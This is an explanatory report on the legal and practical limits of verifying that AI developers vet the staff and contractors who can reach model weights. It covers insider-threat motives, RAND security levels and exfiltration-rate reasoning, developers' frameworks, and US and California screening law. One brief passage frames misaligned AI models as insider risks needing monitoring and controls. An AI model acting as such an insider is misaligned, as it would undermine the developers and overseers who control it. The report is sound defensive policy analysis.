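# Legal and practical limits on verifying the vetting of AI lab staff and contractors

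## Who can reach model weights, and what vetting is

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, say they vet the people who can access the weights. Vetting is the whole process of deciding whether to trust a person with access. It includes a background check, which gathers records of the person's identity, criminal history, education and past jobs, as well as judging those records and repeating checks later. How far anyone outside the company can confirm that vetting happened depends on employment law, the quality of the records and what an employer is allowed to show outsiders.

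### Why insiders are a separate problem

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than a developer's other secrets. At the time, published estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Because the copy runs on the thief's own machines, the developer cannot restrict or monitor its use.

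Most computer security exists to keep strangers out. An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it or could, and is already past those defences. Encryption, for example, does not stop someone whose job requires the key. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, who disagreed about how feasible many attacks were but generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

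*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state among insiders' possible motives. An outside power can also create an insider. RAND describes bribery, extortion and the placing of trained candidates in sensitive jobs, and adds that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. For example, someone posing as a campaigner for openness might approach an employee who thinks AI companies should be more open. This is difficult for vetting because such an employee has no hostile intent when hired and may never believe they have any. The US government's definition of insider threat, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

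According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, even leading developers have acknowledged that their current defences cannot stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that some developers were recruiting from US intelligence agencies.

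### Who has access

Six groups of people may be able to reach the weights, and only some of them work for the developer.

Researchers fine-tune trained models and study their internal workings, and RAND noted that much of the popular software for this work gives its users the full weights. Infrastructure engineers run the training clusters and move finished models to the servers that handle customer requests. Security staff administer the access controls and encryption keys, so they may be able to give themselves access to the weights. Contractors employed by other firms can fill any of these roles. RAND's examples include specialists who configure servers and outside teams who handle security alerts. Cloud administrators work for the company that rents out the machines and may control the systems that store the weights. Data-centre technicians handle the hardware itself. RAND also includes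 cleaners and maintenance crews, because anyone who can enter the room where the hardware is kept can plug a device into it.

Access to a developer's code is different from access to its model weights. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anyone at the company with access to its main code repository could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere under strict controls. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) makes the same distinction when it scores companies on their pledge to limit weight access to people whose jobs require it, giving no credit for restrictions that cover only data or code.

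Some people with access to the weights can do much more with them than others. RAND suggested letting approved researchers run any code they like on the weights while capping what leaves the server at, for example, one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, a researcher acting alone would need 1,000 months to steal a one-terabyte model. Because a thief could compress the weights, and part of a model may also be dangerous, RAND advised assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. With a tenfold reduction, the theft would still take one researcher 100 months, or more than eight years, but fifty working together could do it in two months. Someone with permission to copy the whole model would not be slowed by the cap.

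Vetting matters less where technical limits on access are tighter, and most for the few people to whom no limit applies. One of RAND's benchmarks allows 100 people rate-limited access, 50 people direct access on an isolated network and 20 people the ability to copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

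Pistillo and colleagues argue that insider-risk programmes should also cover AI models with authorised access to sensitive government systems. They propose adversarial testing, monitoring and technical controls.

### The steps of vetting

A full vetting process has eight steps, though many employers skip or merge some of them.

Vetting starts with the employer confirming that the candidate is the person named on the documents. Remote hiring has made this harder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites North Korean operatives who won US technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, some of them using "laptop farms", collections of company laptops they controlled remotely. If the employer gets this step wrong, its later checks will cover the wrong person's records.

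Record checks come next, and the employer usually buys them from a screening vendor, which US law calls a consumer reporting agency. Gekker and colleagues describe standard commercial checks as typically covering only criminal records and past employment. A government clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment and social media. Interviews can fill part of this gap, since an interviewer can ask a candidate about an unexplained year or a second job and ask referees whether the candidate's account is true.

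The next step is adjudication, in which someone decides, under stated criteria, whether anything in the file rules the person out. An old conviction for a minor drug offence might not matter for work on model weights, but a recent one for stealing trade secrets almost certainly would. A separate RAND report on government vetting describes the formal versions US agencies use, called "suitability" and "fitness" determinations, in which an agency weighs a person's character and conduct against the standards for federal or contractor work. A private employer can write its own criteria, within the law, but might not write any.

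If the decision is favourable, an administrator adds the person's account to the group that can reach the weights. Monitoring then begins, through logs, automated alerts and colleagues' observations. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had seen worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, although most of the cases had no such recorded warning.

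Circumstances change after hiring, so the employer repeats the checks. Gekker and colleagues recommend doing this periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. When someone leaves, the employer closes their accounts, collects their devices and reminds them of any duty of confidentiality.

Each step leaves, or should leave, a record:

| Step | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
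| Identity proof | Note or copy of the documents, with date and examiner | Human resources |
| Record checks | Signed consent, the order, the vendor's report | Vendor and human resources |
| Interviews | Notes, if the interviewer keeps them | Hiring manager or human resources |
| Adjudication | Decision, reasons and criteria; sometimes nothing if the report was clear | Human resources, legal or security |
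| Grant of access | Approval request and entry in the access system | IT or security |
| Monitoring | Access logs, alerts, reports from colleagues | Security |
| Re-check | New report and new decision, both dated | Vendor and human resources |
| Exit | Time of account closure, receipt for devices | IT and human resources |

Human resources holds most of the early records, and the technical teams hold most of the later ones. Neither set is enough to show that vetting came before access. To show that, someone has to take the list of accounts that can reach the weights and match each name to a dated decision. For a contractor or a cloud administrator, another company may hold the early records.

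Developers also have a good reason not to publish some of this material, since a malicious insider could use a detailed account of the defences. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore proposes that developers give most evidence on insider threats to regulators in confidence.

### Four claims in one sentence

When a company says it vets everyone with access to its weights, a listener may infer four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that a vetting policy exists, that somebody carried out the checks, that the checks were accurate, and that the people are trustworthy.

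Suppose an AI developer's written policy requires a background check before anyone can reach the weights. Ruth Calder, a hypothetical infrastructure engineer, first works there as a contractor with access to the weights. When the developer hires her permanently, its human resources staff assume that the staffing agency checked her, but the agency assumed that the developer would. Nobody orders a check, and she keeps her access. An outsider who read the policy would find nothing wrong with it.

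Now suppose somebody does order the check. The vendor searches court records under the name and addresses Calder supplied. The report wrongly comes back clear, because she has a fraud conviction under an earlier surname in a state she left off the form. An auditor who pulled her file would find a signed consent, a dated report and an approval, all genuine.

Suppose instead that Calder has no conviction, her degree and past jobs are as she described them, and the report is accurate. Fourteen months later, a man working for a foreign intelligence service tells her he runs a transparency campaign and persuades her to copy some files for him. No search on the day of hiring could have found this, because it had not happened yet. A more ordinary failure is also possible if Calder does have the fraud conviction. The report lists it, but a manager in a hurry approves her anyway.

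The reverse inferences also fail. Calder might be entirely trustworthy even though nobody ever checked her, so years without a known theft are weak evidence that a developer's vetting works, or even that it takes place.

Each of the four claims needs different evidence. A reviewer can confirm that a policy exists by reading it. To find out whether the checks took place, the reviewer needs to compare personnel records with the access list. Confirming that the results are accurate is harder, because it requires comparing the vendor's results with the underlying court, university or employer records. No record shows whether someone is trustworthy, so the reviewer has to judge that from the person's conduct over time.

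### RAND's security levels and what followed

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that later standards build on. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank systems by the attackers they could probably stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. SL1 and SL2 include staff training, and SL2 adds drills such as fake phishing emails, but SL2's threat model leaves out insiders. Background checks for all employees begin at SL3, with "extensive screening" every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 includes an insider-threat programme for everybody with internal access and a stricter one for people with direct access to the weights. The stricter programme is modelled on the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody may work on the system alone,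 however senior they are.

RAND did not offer these benchmarks as a standard or a compliance regime. SL3 includes extensive personnel screening, but RAND did not define it beyond referring readers to government guides on insider threats, so two developers could both say they meet that item and mean quite different things. RAND also judged SL5 out of reach at the time.

Several groups have since extended the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the techniques and know-how behind the models. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, so the reliability of many more staff matters. The paper's scheme adds insider-threat programmes at the third level and vetting to government standards at the top two.

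In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, while SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and, as their paper discloses, could gain from the public-private partnerships they recommend. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, with personnel security as one strand.

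The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has convened a task force to specify the top level in enough detail for a developer to build to it. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a working group on personnel security and names a draft technical standard among the task force's main products. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published that standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. It grades staff by the sensitivity of what they can reach.

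## What AI developers say publicly about vetting

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document setting out the severe risks their models could pose and what the company will do about them. The research organisation METR compared twelve of these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven cover the security of model weights. The passages on weight security mostly describe technical barriers and limits on who has access, with very little on whether anyone checks people before giving them access.

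### What the frameworks contain

The table shows the closest that each of seven developers' frameworks comes to discussing the people who can access the weights. The Anthropic and xAI entries come from their mid-2026 frameworks, and the other five from the versions METR quoted in December 2025. The last column also draws on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which looked for outside verification in frameworks from the same twelve companies.

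| Developer and framework | Closest wording on people with access | Background checks | Outside testing of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Searching logs for "concerning behavior by insiders" | None in the main text | Roughly yearly third-party review, of procedure only |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "Access Management" | None in METR's extract | "Independent security audits" for models with High capability |
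| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Security levels "in line with the RAND framework" | None in METR's extract | No substantive process |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | "Access is strictly limited to a small number of experts" | None in METR's extract | No substantive process |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | "Limiting access to weights of the most capable models" | None in METR's extract | Simulated attacks, "using third parties where appropriate" |
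| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | "Members of the correct Critical Permission Groups" | None in METR's extract | No substantive process |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | "Personnel safeguards" | None in the security section | "SOC 2 Type II evaluations" |

The developers don't promise background checks in these passages, so they don't specify how thorough the checks would be, how often they would be repeated or whether they would cover contractors. METR shortened the passages it quoted, in OpenAI's case to little more than a list of headings, so the full documents may include commitments that the excerpts omit.

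Google DeepMind comes closest to a commitment to vetting, because it bases its security levels on RAND's, and RAND's level 3 includes background checks and regular re-screening. Google DeepMind assigns level 2 to a model that could help people make biological weapons and level 3 to one that could greatly speed up AI research. It recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, and says the whole field would have to adopt it. But it treats the levels as goals and expects the concrete measures behind them to change substantially, so nobody could hold it to RAND's list.

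xAI (2026) uses the phrase "personnel safeguards" in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, but in a sentence about protecting users' data, and without explaining it. xAI also names insiders among the attackers it defends against, and bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for companies that hold sensitive federal information. That standard requires an organisation to screen people before they get access to a system, and to screen them again under conditions the organisation sets. xAI may therefore screen its staff, but basing a security programme on a standard is not the same as meeting every requirement in it.

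Meta, Microsoft and Amazon concentrate on restricting access, which reduces the number of people who need vetting. Meta would limit access to its most dangerous models to a few experts, though expertise doesn't show that someone is loyal. Microsoft expects such models to need "high-trust developer environments", meaning hardened workstations rather than trusted people. Amazon's engineers must belong to a permission group and log in with a hardware token. In the passage METR quotes, Amazon does not explain what checks someone must pass to join the group.

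Security concerns do not explain this silence very well. Developers have good reason to keep some details private, such as which databases a screening vendor searches, because an impostor might use them to prepare. But disclosing that a company checks criminal records and past jobs would not help an impostor, because candidates learn this when they apply.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about insiders

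Anthropic has discussed insiders in several documents, mostly in terms of limiting what they can do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes recommendations for the whole industry. One applies once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. At that point, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, would get little help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic suggests dividing up internal systems, restricting what staff can do and monitoring them. Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

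A company that achieved all this would depend less on vetting. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The policy also refers to "regular-clearance" staff, which suggests that Anthropic sorts employees into clearance levels. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 that mentions multiple clearance levels and a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks. Anthropic does not explain in either place how someone gets a clearance, and "clearance" may refer only to computer permissions.

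In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect its model weights, none of which involves vetting people. Under these controls, for example, a second employee must approve access requests, network limits slow large transfers, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

Anthropic designed these defences to stop unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones, whom it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The definition doesn't depend on skill or foreign backing, so it includes ordinary engineers with the right permissions, and vetting matters most for people like that. Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. It records that until May 2025 the policy had a narrower exclusion,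 which explicitly left out only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic has publicly acknowledged weak screening of contractors who could use its models but had no access to the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through human feedback platforms, all vetted by outside vendors, could use models whose filters against biological weapons were not running. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the would-be weapons makers it plans for. It added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

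Anthropic then had an AI model search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. After excluding transcripts from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate testing, staff read the remaining 62 flagged transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

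The contractors had been through some kind of check, so a claim that they were vetted could have been true even though the vetting was weak. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The public learned about the weak screening from Anthropic, fifteen months after it began and four months after it ended.

The outside reviews in Anthropic's policy might not have found the problem sooner. About once a year, a third party assesses whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy has no vetting procedure. Outside reviewers may also comment on Risk Reports, but Anthropic has to arrange this only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, asks for it. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked by August.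 Anthropic looks for reviewers with expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, and judging a background check takes different expertise.

### How independent graders scored weight security

Two studies have graded companies on weight security, and both graded what the companies publish, which may differ from what they do.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On security measures for the model weights, Amazon scored 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI zero. Amazon scored highest because it wrote nearly three pages about its security infrastructure, including the names of its encryption standards, so a high score here is poor evidence that a company vets its staff.

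No company scored above 25% on outside verification that the security measures are sufficient. The study also found that most companies left themselves discretion with phrases such as "as appropriate", which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

Some of these scores are out of date. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had appropriate security standards, but its June 2026 framework names encryption, role-based access and a government standard. Stelling and colleagues credited Anthropic's earlier policy with detailed measures in six areas, including the workforce. Anthropic has since dropped fixed lists of required controls from the policy because it found them too rigid, and now describes its current controls in Risk Reports. These reports give readers more recent information, but promising to report on current practice is a weaker commitment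 than promising to keep a particular control.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on pledges they made from 2023 onwards. For weight security, the researchers looked for public evidence of cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

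The average understates the leading developers' scores, because the sixteen companies included some that largely do not develop models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. If the three items counted equally, those five must have earned about eight of the fifteen points available to them. The evidence stops at the end of 2024. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and they accepted that a company might have security reasons for publishing none. They did not score background checks separately, so even full marks would not have shown that a company vets anyone.

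### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more explicit. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models and, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased model parameters" (the weights). The same measure covers access to the systems that manage the weights.

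This covers more people than a list of current users would. Someone with read access can copy the weights, and someone with write access can alter them. "Might reasonably obtain" would presumably include a security administrator who has no access today but could grant it to herself. Contractors are covered too, so a developer could not defend its failure to check Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer, by saying she worked for a staffing agency at the time.

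The measure does not specify how thorough the background check should be, how often to repeat it or which results should rule someone out. A developer could search one criminal database once, at hiring, and reasonably say it had carried out a background check. European data-protection law also limits the use of criminal records, so the same measure may lead to different checks in different countries. Other measures against insiders include training staff to recognise and report threats, and restricting entry to data centres to people who need to be there.

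The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Six of the seven developers in the table therefore accepted a measure on background checks that does not appear in the framework passages quoted there. The omission is clearest in xAI's framework. xAI uses some of the Code's terms there and, in line with the Code, promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that names the attackers it defends against, including insiders, but the security section does not mention the checks.

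The missing detail may be in documents the public cannot see. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. A developer could describe its screening to the Office and leave it out of what it publishes. According to the European Commission, signatories have also set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently.

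Until recently the AI Office could do little with the information it received. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission's enforcement powers begin a year later, on 2 August 2026. From that date it can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The power to request information matters most for vetting, because the Commission could use it to ask a developer how many people can access the weights and how many of them it has checked. The Commission would still be relying on the developer's own account unless it also asked for the underlying records.

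### US disclosure laws and false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. METR quotes the provision that requires a developer to describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". A developer therefore has to address insiders, but it could do so with encryption and access controls alone, without addressing vetting. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their approach to safety.

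SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer that publishes a promise to re-check everyone with weight access each year risks a fine if it misses someone, a risk it can avoid by publishing nothing about re-checks. This may be one reason Anthropic keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework also covers how Anthropic protects model weights.

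The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments adopted before the bill passed exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Suppose Calder's employer announces that it has vetted everyone who can reach its weights, honestly believing that the staffing agency checked her. The announcement is false, but the company might well escape a penalty. Its case would be weaker if it had never asked the agency, because a court could find that relying on a guess was unreasonable.

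A false claim in a voluntary policy or a press interview could count as a deceptive practice under US consumer law, but a regulator would have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under US securities law, if a company selling shares to the public makes a materially false statement in its registration document, investors can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

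These penalties can be imposed only if someone discovers that the statement was false. The people who handle personnel files and access lists are best placed to notice a missing background check, and some of them may work for contractors. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

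## What US employment law lets a developer check

US law limits what a developer can check when it vets its staff. Federal law sets conditions on buying a background check, and California restricts when an employer may ask about a criminal record and how far back a vendor may report one. No US law requires frontier developers as a group to screen the people who can access model weights, so they have to follow much the same rules as ordinary employers.

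Ruth Calder, the hypothetical infrastructure engineer, now applies directly to a developer in San Francisco. The job pays $300,000 a year and includes access to the weights. Nine years ago a court in another state convicted her of fraud and put her on probation.

### From application to offer

The developer can interview Calder, test her skills, call her former employers and confirm her degree, but it cannot yet ask whether she has a criminal record. The California Legislature's *AB1008* (2017), known as the Fair Chance Act, bars employers with five or more staff from asking about or considering convictions until they have made a conditional offer, one that depends on later checks. Lawyers call such rules fair-chance laws. Making the offer first protects the applicant, because if the developer withdraws it just after a criminal check, she can guess why.

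State regulations also rule out the obvious workarounds. The California Civil Rights Department's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated Decision Systems* (2025) counts internet searches for criminal history as inquiries and bans phrases such as "No Felons" from job adverts. If Calder brings up her conviction in an interview, the developer must disregard it until it has made an offer. If an interviewer unlawfully asks about her conviction and she does not disclose it, the developer cannot later hold that against her.

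San Francisco's ordinance follows the same sequence. According to the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *San Francisco Fair Chance Ordinance Amendment*, the ordinance has applied to employers with five or more people since October 2018. Those five can work anywhere. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco shields workers from certain out of state criminal records* (2026) reports that the ordinance covers jobs involving as little as eight hours' work a week in the city, and that staffing agencies count as employers. A developer based elsewhere could therefore be covered if one of its engineers works one day a week in a San Francisco office.

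### Consent and the vendor's report

After making the offer, the developer orders a report from a screening vendor. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies to these reports even when they contain nothing about credit. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, the developer must use a separate document to tell Calder only that it may obtain a report, and must get her written consent. It must also certify to the vendor that it has done so. Before rejecting her even partly because of the report, it must give her a copy and a written description of her rights.

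California also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). When enacted in 1975, it covered only information from personal interviews, according to the history in the California Court of Appeal's *R. Kemp v. The Superior Court of Orange County* (2022). Since 1998 it has covered vendors' reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, however the vendor gathered the information.

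California's *Civil Code section 1786.16* requires the developer's disclosure to name the vendor and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The developer must also give Calder a box to tick if she wants a copy of the report. If she ticks it, the developer must send her the copy within three business days of receiving the report, even if the report is clear and she has the job. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that a person can claim $10,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

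These steps leave a dated disclosure and a signed consent, which show that the developer was ready to order a check on Calder, but not that the report arrived or that anyone read it. The California Civil Rights Department requires employers to keep personnel records, including their selection criteria, for four years after making the record or the decision, whichever is later. An outside reviewer who asks about someone hired six years ago may find that the developer has lawfully destroyed the file.

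### Old convictions, arrests and gossip

Federal law lets background-check companies report convictions of any age. The U.S. Code generally bars them from reporting arrests, civil judgments and other adverse information after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. But these limits don't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, and nearly every engineer and researcher with access to the weights probably earns that much.

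California's limit is stricter. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, ICRAA bars vendors from reporting convictions more than seven years after the case ended or the person left prison, whatever the salary. Calder's vendor therefore has to leave out her fraud conviction. A reviewer who finds a clear report in a Californian personnel file cannot tell whether the person has an old conviction or none at all.

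In 2020 a vendor, Accurate Background, told Amazon about an applicant's 2011 conviction, and Amazon withdrew a job offer. The applicant, Kemp, sued Accurate. Accurate argued that the seven-year limit ran from the end of Kemp's parole in 2014, and that federal law overrode ICRAA in any case. The California Court of Appeal rejected both arguments and let the claim proceed.

ICRAA's seven-year limit applies to vendors, so a California developer outside San Francisco could have its own staff search court records and find Calder's conviction. San Francisco's ordinance bars employers from considering a conviction more than seven years after sentencing, even if their own staff find it. It makes exceptions for people who work with children, dependent adults or those aged 65 and over, but not for people who guard trade secrets. The city's seven years run from sentencing and the state's from release,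 so a San Francisco employer may have to ignore a conviction that a vendor can lawfully report, for example if the person was sentenced twelve years ago and left prison five years ago.

California also forbids employers to consider an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. If prosecutors charged Calder with stealing trade secrets and later dropped the case, the developer could not consider the arrest when deciding whether to hire or promote her. It could consider the arrest while she was still on bail awaiting trial. Employers also may not consider sealed or dismissed convictions.

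ICRAA also restricts how a vendor can use gossip. If a former colleague says that Calder used to take confidential files home, the vendor must try to confirm this with a second, independent source before reporting it, unless the colleague is the best possible source. This protects Calder from a colleague with a grudge, but it could also keep remarks that might worry a security team out of the report.

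### Judging a recent conviction

If Calder's fraud conviction were only four years old, the vendor could report it and the developer could act on it, but not under a blanket rule. The Fair Chance Act requires the developer to assess individually whether the conviction has a "direct and adverse relationship" with the duties of the job, weighing how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. Fraud seems clearly relevant to work on model weights, while drunk driving probably isn't.

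If the developer still wants to withdraw the offer, it has to send Calder a written notice that names the conviction and includes a copy of the report. She then has at least five business days to reply, and five more if she disputes the report and is gathering evidence. The developer must consider her reply. If it still rejects her, it must tell her in writing that she can complain to the state.

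California's statute allows employers to write down the assessment but doesn't require it, and they can reject someone without explaining their reasoning. If the developer decides that the conviction doesn't matter and hires Calder, it doesn't have to send her any notice either. A reviewer might then find a report that lists a fraud conviction and a record that Calder was later given access, but nothing to show whether anyone considered the risk.

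### Debts, social media and lie detectors

Large debts can make a person easier to bribe, but California bars most employers from using credit reports in hiring decisions. One exception covers jobs with access to trade secrets, which must be valuable because they are secret and which the employer must take reasonable steps to protect. Unreleased model weights should qualify, but weights that anyone can download would not. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that the developer must tell the candidate which exception it is relying on. Under California's *Civil Code section 1785.20.5*, a candidate who asks for a copy of the credit report gets it free, at the same time as the employer.

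The developer can read Calder's public posts, subject to the limits on looking for criminal history. It cannot ask for the passwords to her personal accounts or make her open them in front of an interviewer. If it pays a vendor to compile a report on her posts, ICRAA will probably apply, because the report would describe her character or way of life. Reading someone's posts also tends to reveal their religion, ethnicity or health, and a rejected candidate might argue that they were turned down for one of these.

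The CIA and the National Security Agency give lie-detector tests to their applicants, but a private developer generally can't. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or even request a test. It has narrow exceptions for certain security firms and drug companies. Another exception lets an employer request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access to what was lost. So the developer might be able to ask Calder to take a test after the weights leaked, but not before giving her access to them.

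### Checks on existing staff

Most of these rules still apply after hiring. ICRAA's definition of employment purposes, as FindLaw reproduces it, includes deciding whether to promote, reassign or keep someone. CalChamber's *Revised California Criminal History Regulations Took Effect October 1* (2023) says that the Fair Chance Act also covers existing employees who seek a different position with their employer, or whom the employer screens because of a change in management or policy.

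A developer that starts screening people with access to model weights every six months, as RAND's security level 3 recommends, cannot simply remove staff whose reports contain a conviction. It has to follow the fair-chance procedure for them too. For each report from a vendor, it also needs to make sure that the disclosure to the employee and the employee's consent cover that check. The rules fit poorly with continuous vetting, in which automated searches run all the time and send an alert when a new record appears. Section 1786.16 does not mention alerts. If each alert counts as a separate report, the developer could have to send the employee a copy every time.

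### New York City and Texas

New York City also makes employers wait for a conditional offer before they ask about convictions. It restricts credit checks, with exceptions that include jobs with regular access to trade secrets. But New York State's seven-year limit on reporting convictions does not apply to a job that pays as much as Calder's, so a developer there could learn about her fraud conviction and weigh it. To reject her because of it, the developer would have to give her its analysis in writing, which would leave a reviewer with better evidence of the decision than California requires.

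Texas has no state fair-chance law for private employers, although Austin has a local one. Elsewhere in Texas, the developer could ask about convictions on the application form. The FCRA applies nationwide, so the developer would still need Calder's written consent before buying a report and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her over it.

| Where Calder applies | Can a vendor report her nine-year-old conviction? | Can the developer reject her over it? |
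|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No | No |
| Elsewhere in California | No | Possibly, if its own staff find the record after the offer and it makes an individual assessment |
| New York City | Yes, at her salary | Possibly, after the offer and a written analysis |
| Texas, outside Austin | Yes | Usually, after giving her a copy of the report |

What a criminal record check can show therefore depends on where the developer hires.

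### The case for the limits

About one in five Californians has a criminal record, and people of color are disproportionately likely to have one, according to *SB 809*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill. A rule barring anyone with a record from working on model weights would therefore exclude a larger share of them than of white applicants. State regulations make a hiring policy with such an unequal effect unlawful unless the employer can show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The committee's figure covers the whole state, and applicants for engineering jobs at AI companies may have records less often, so the rule could exclude far fewer people than that figure suggests.

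There is also a public-safety argument. The City of Sacramento's *Fair Chance Act*, a guide to the state law, explains that steady work helps people with convictions support themselves and makes them less likely to reoffend.

Employers sometimes reject people without the assessment the law requires, or are at least credibly accused of it. HRMorning's *Employer Pays $93K Over Revoked Job Offer* describes a settlement by Signal Hill, a city in Los Angeles County. The state alleged that the city withdrew an offer for a job maintaining its water system because of the applicant's criminal history, without considering whether that history was relevant. One settlement cannot show how common this is, but it does show that the state will enforce the law even when the job involves essential infrastructure, so a developer should not expect much leniency just because its work is sensitive.

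The right to see the report can help the developer as well as the candidate. If the vendor has confused Calder with someone else, she is the person most likely to notice. If she didn't get a copy, the developer would turn away an engineer because of an error that neither of them knew about.

### When a law requires the check

Both Californian laws exempt jobs in which the employer has a legal duty to screen. The Fair Chance Act exempts positions for which federal, state or local law, or the rules of securities industry regulators, require the employer to check criminal records. A brokerage with a legal duty to check its traders could therefore ask about convictions before making an offer, but an AI developer could not.

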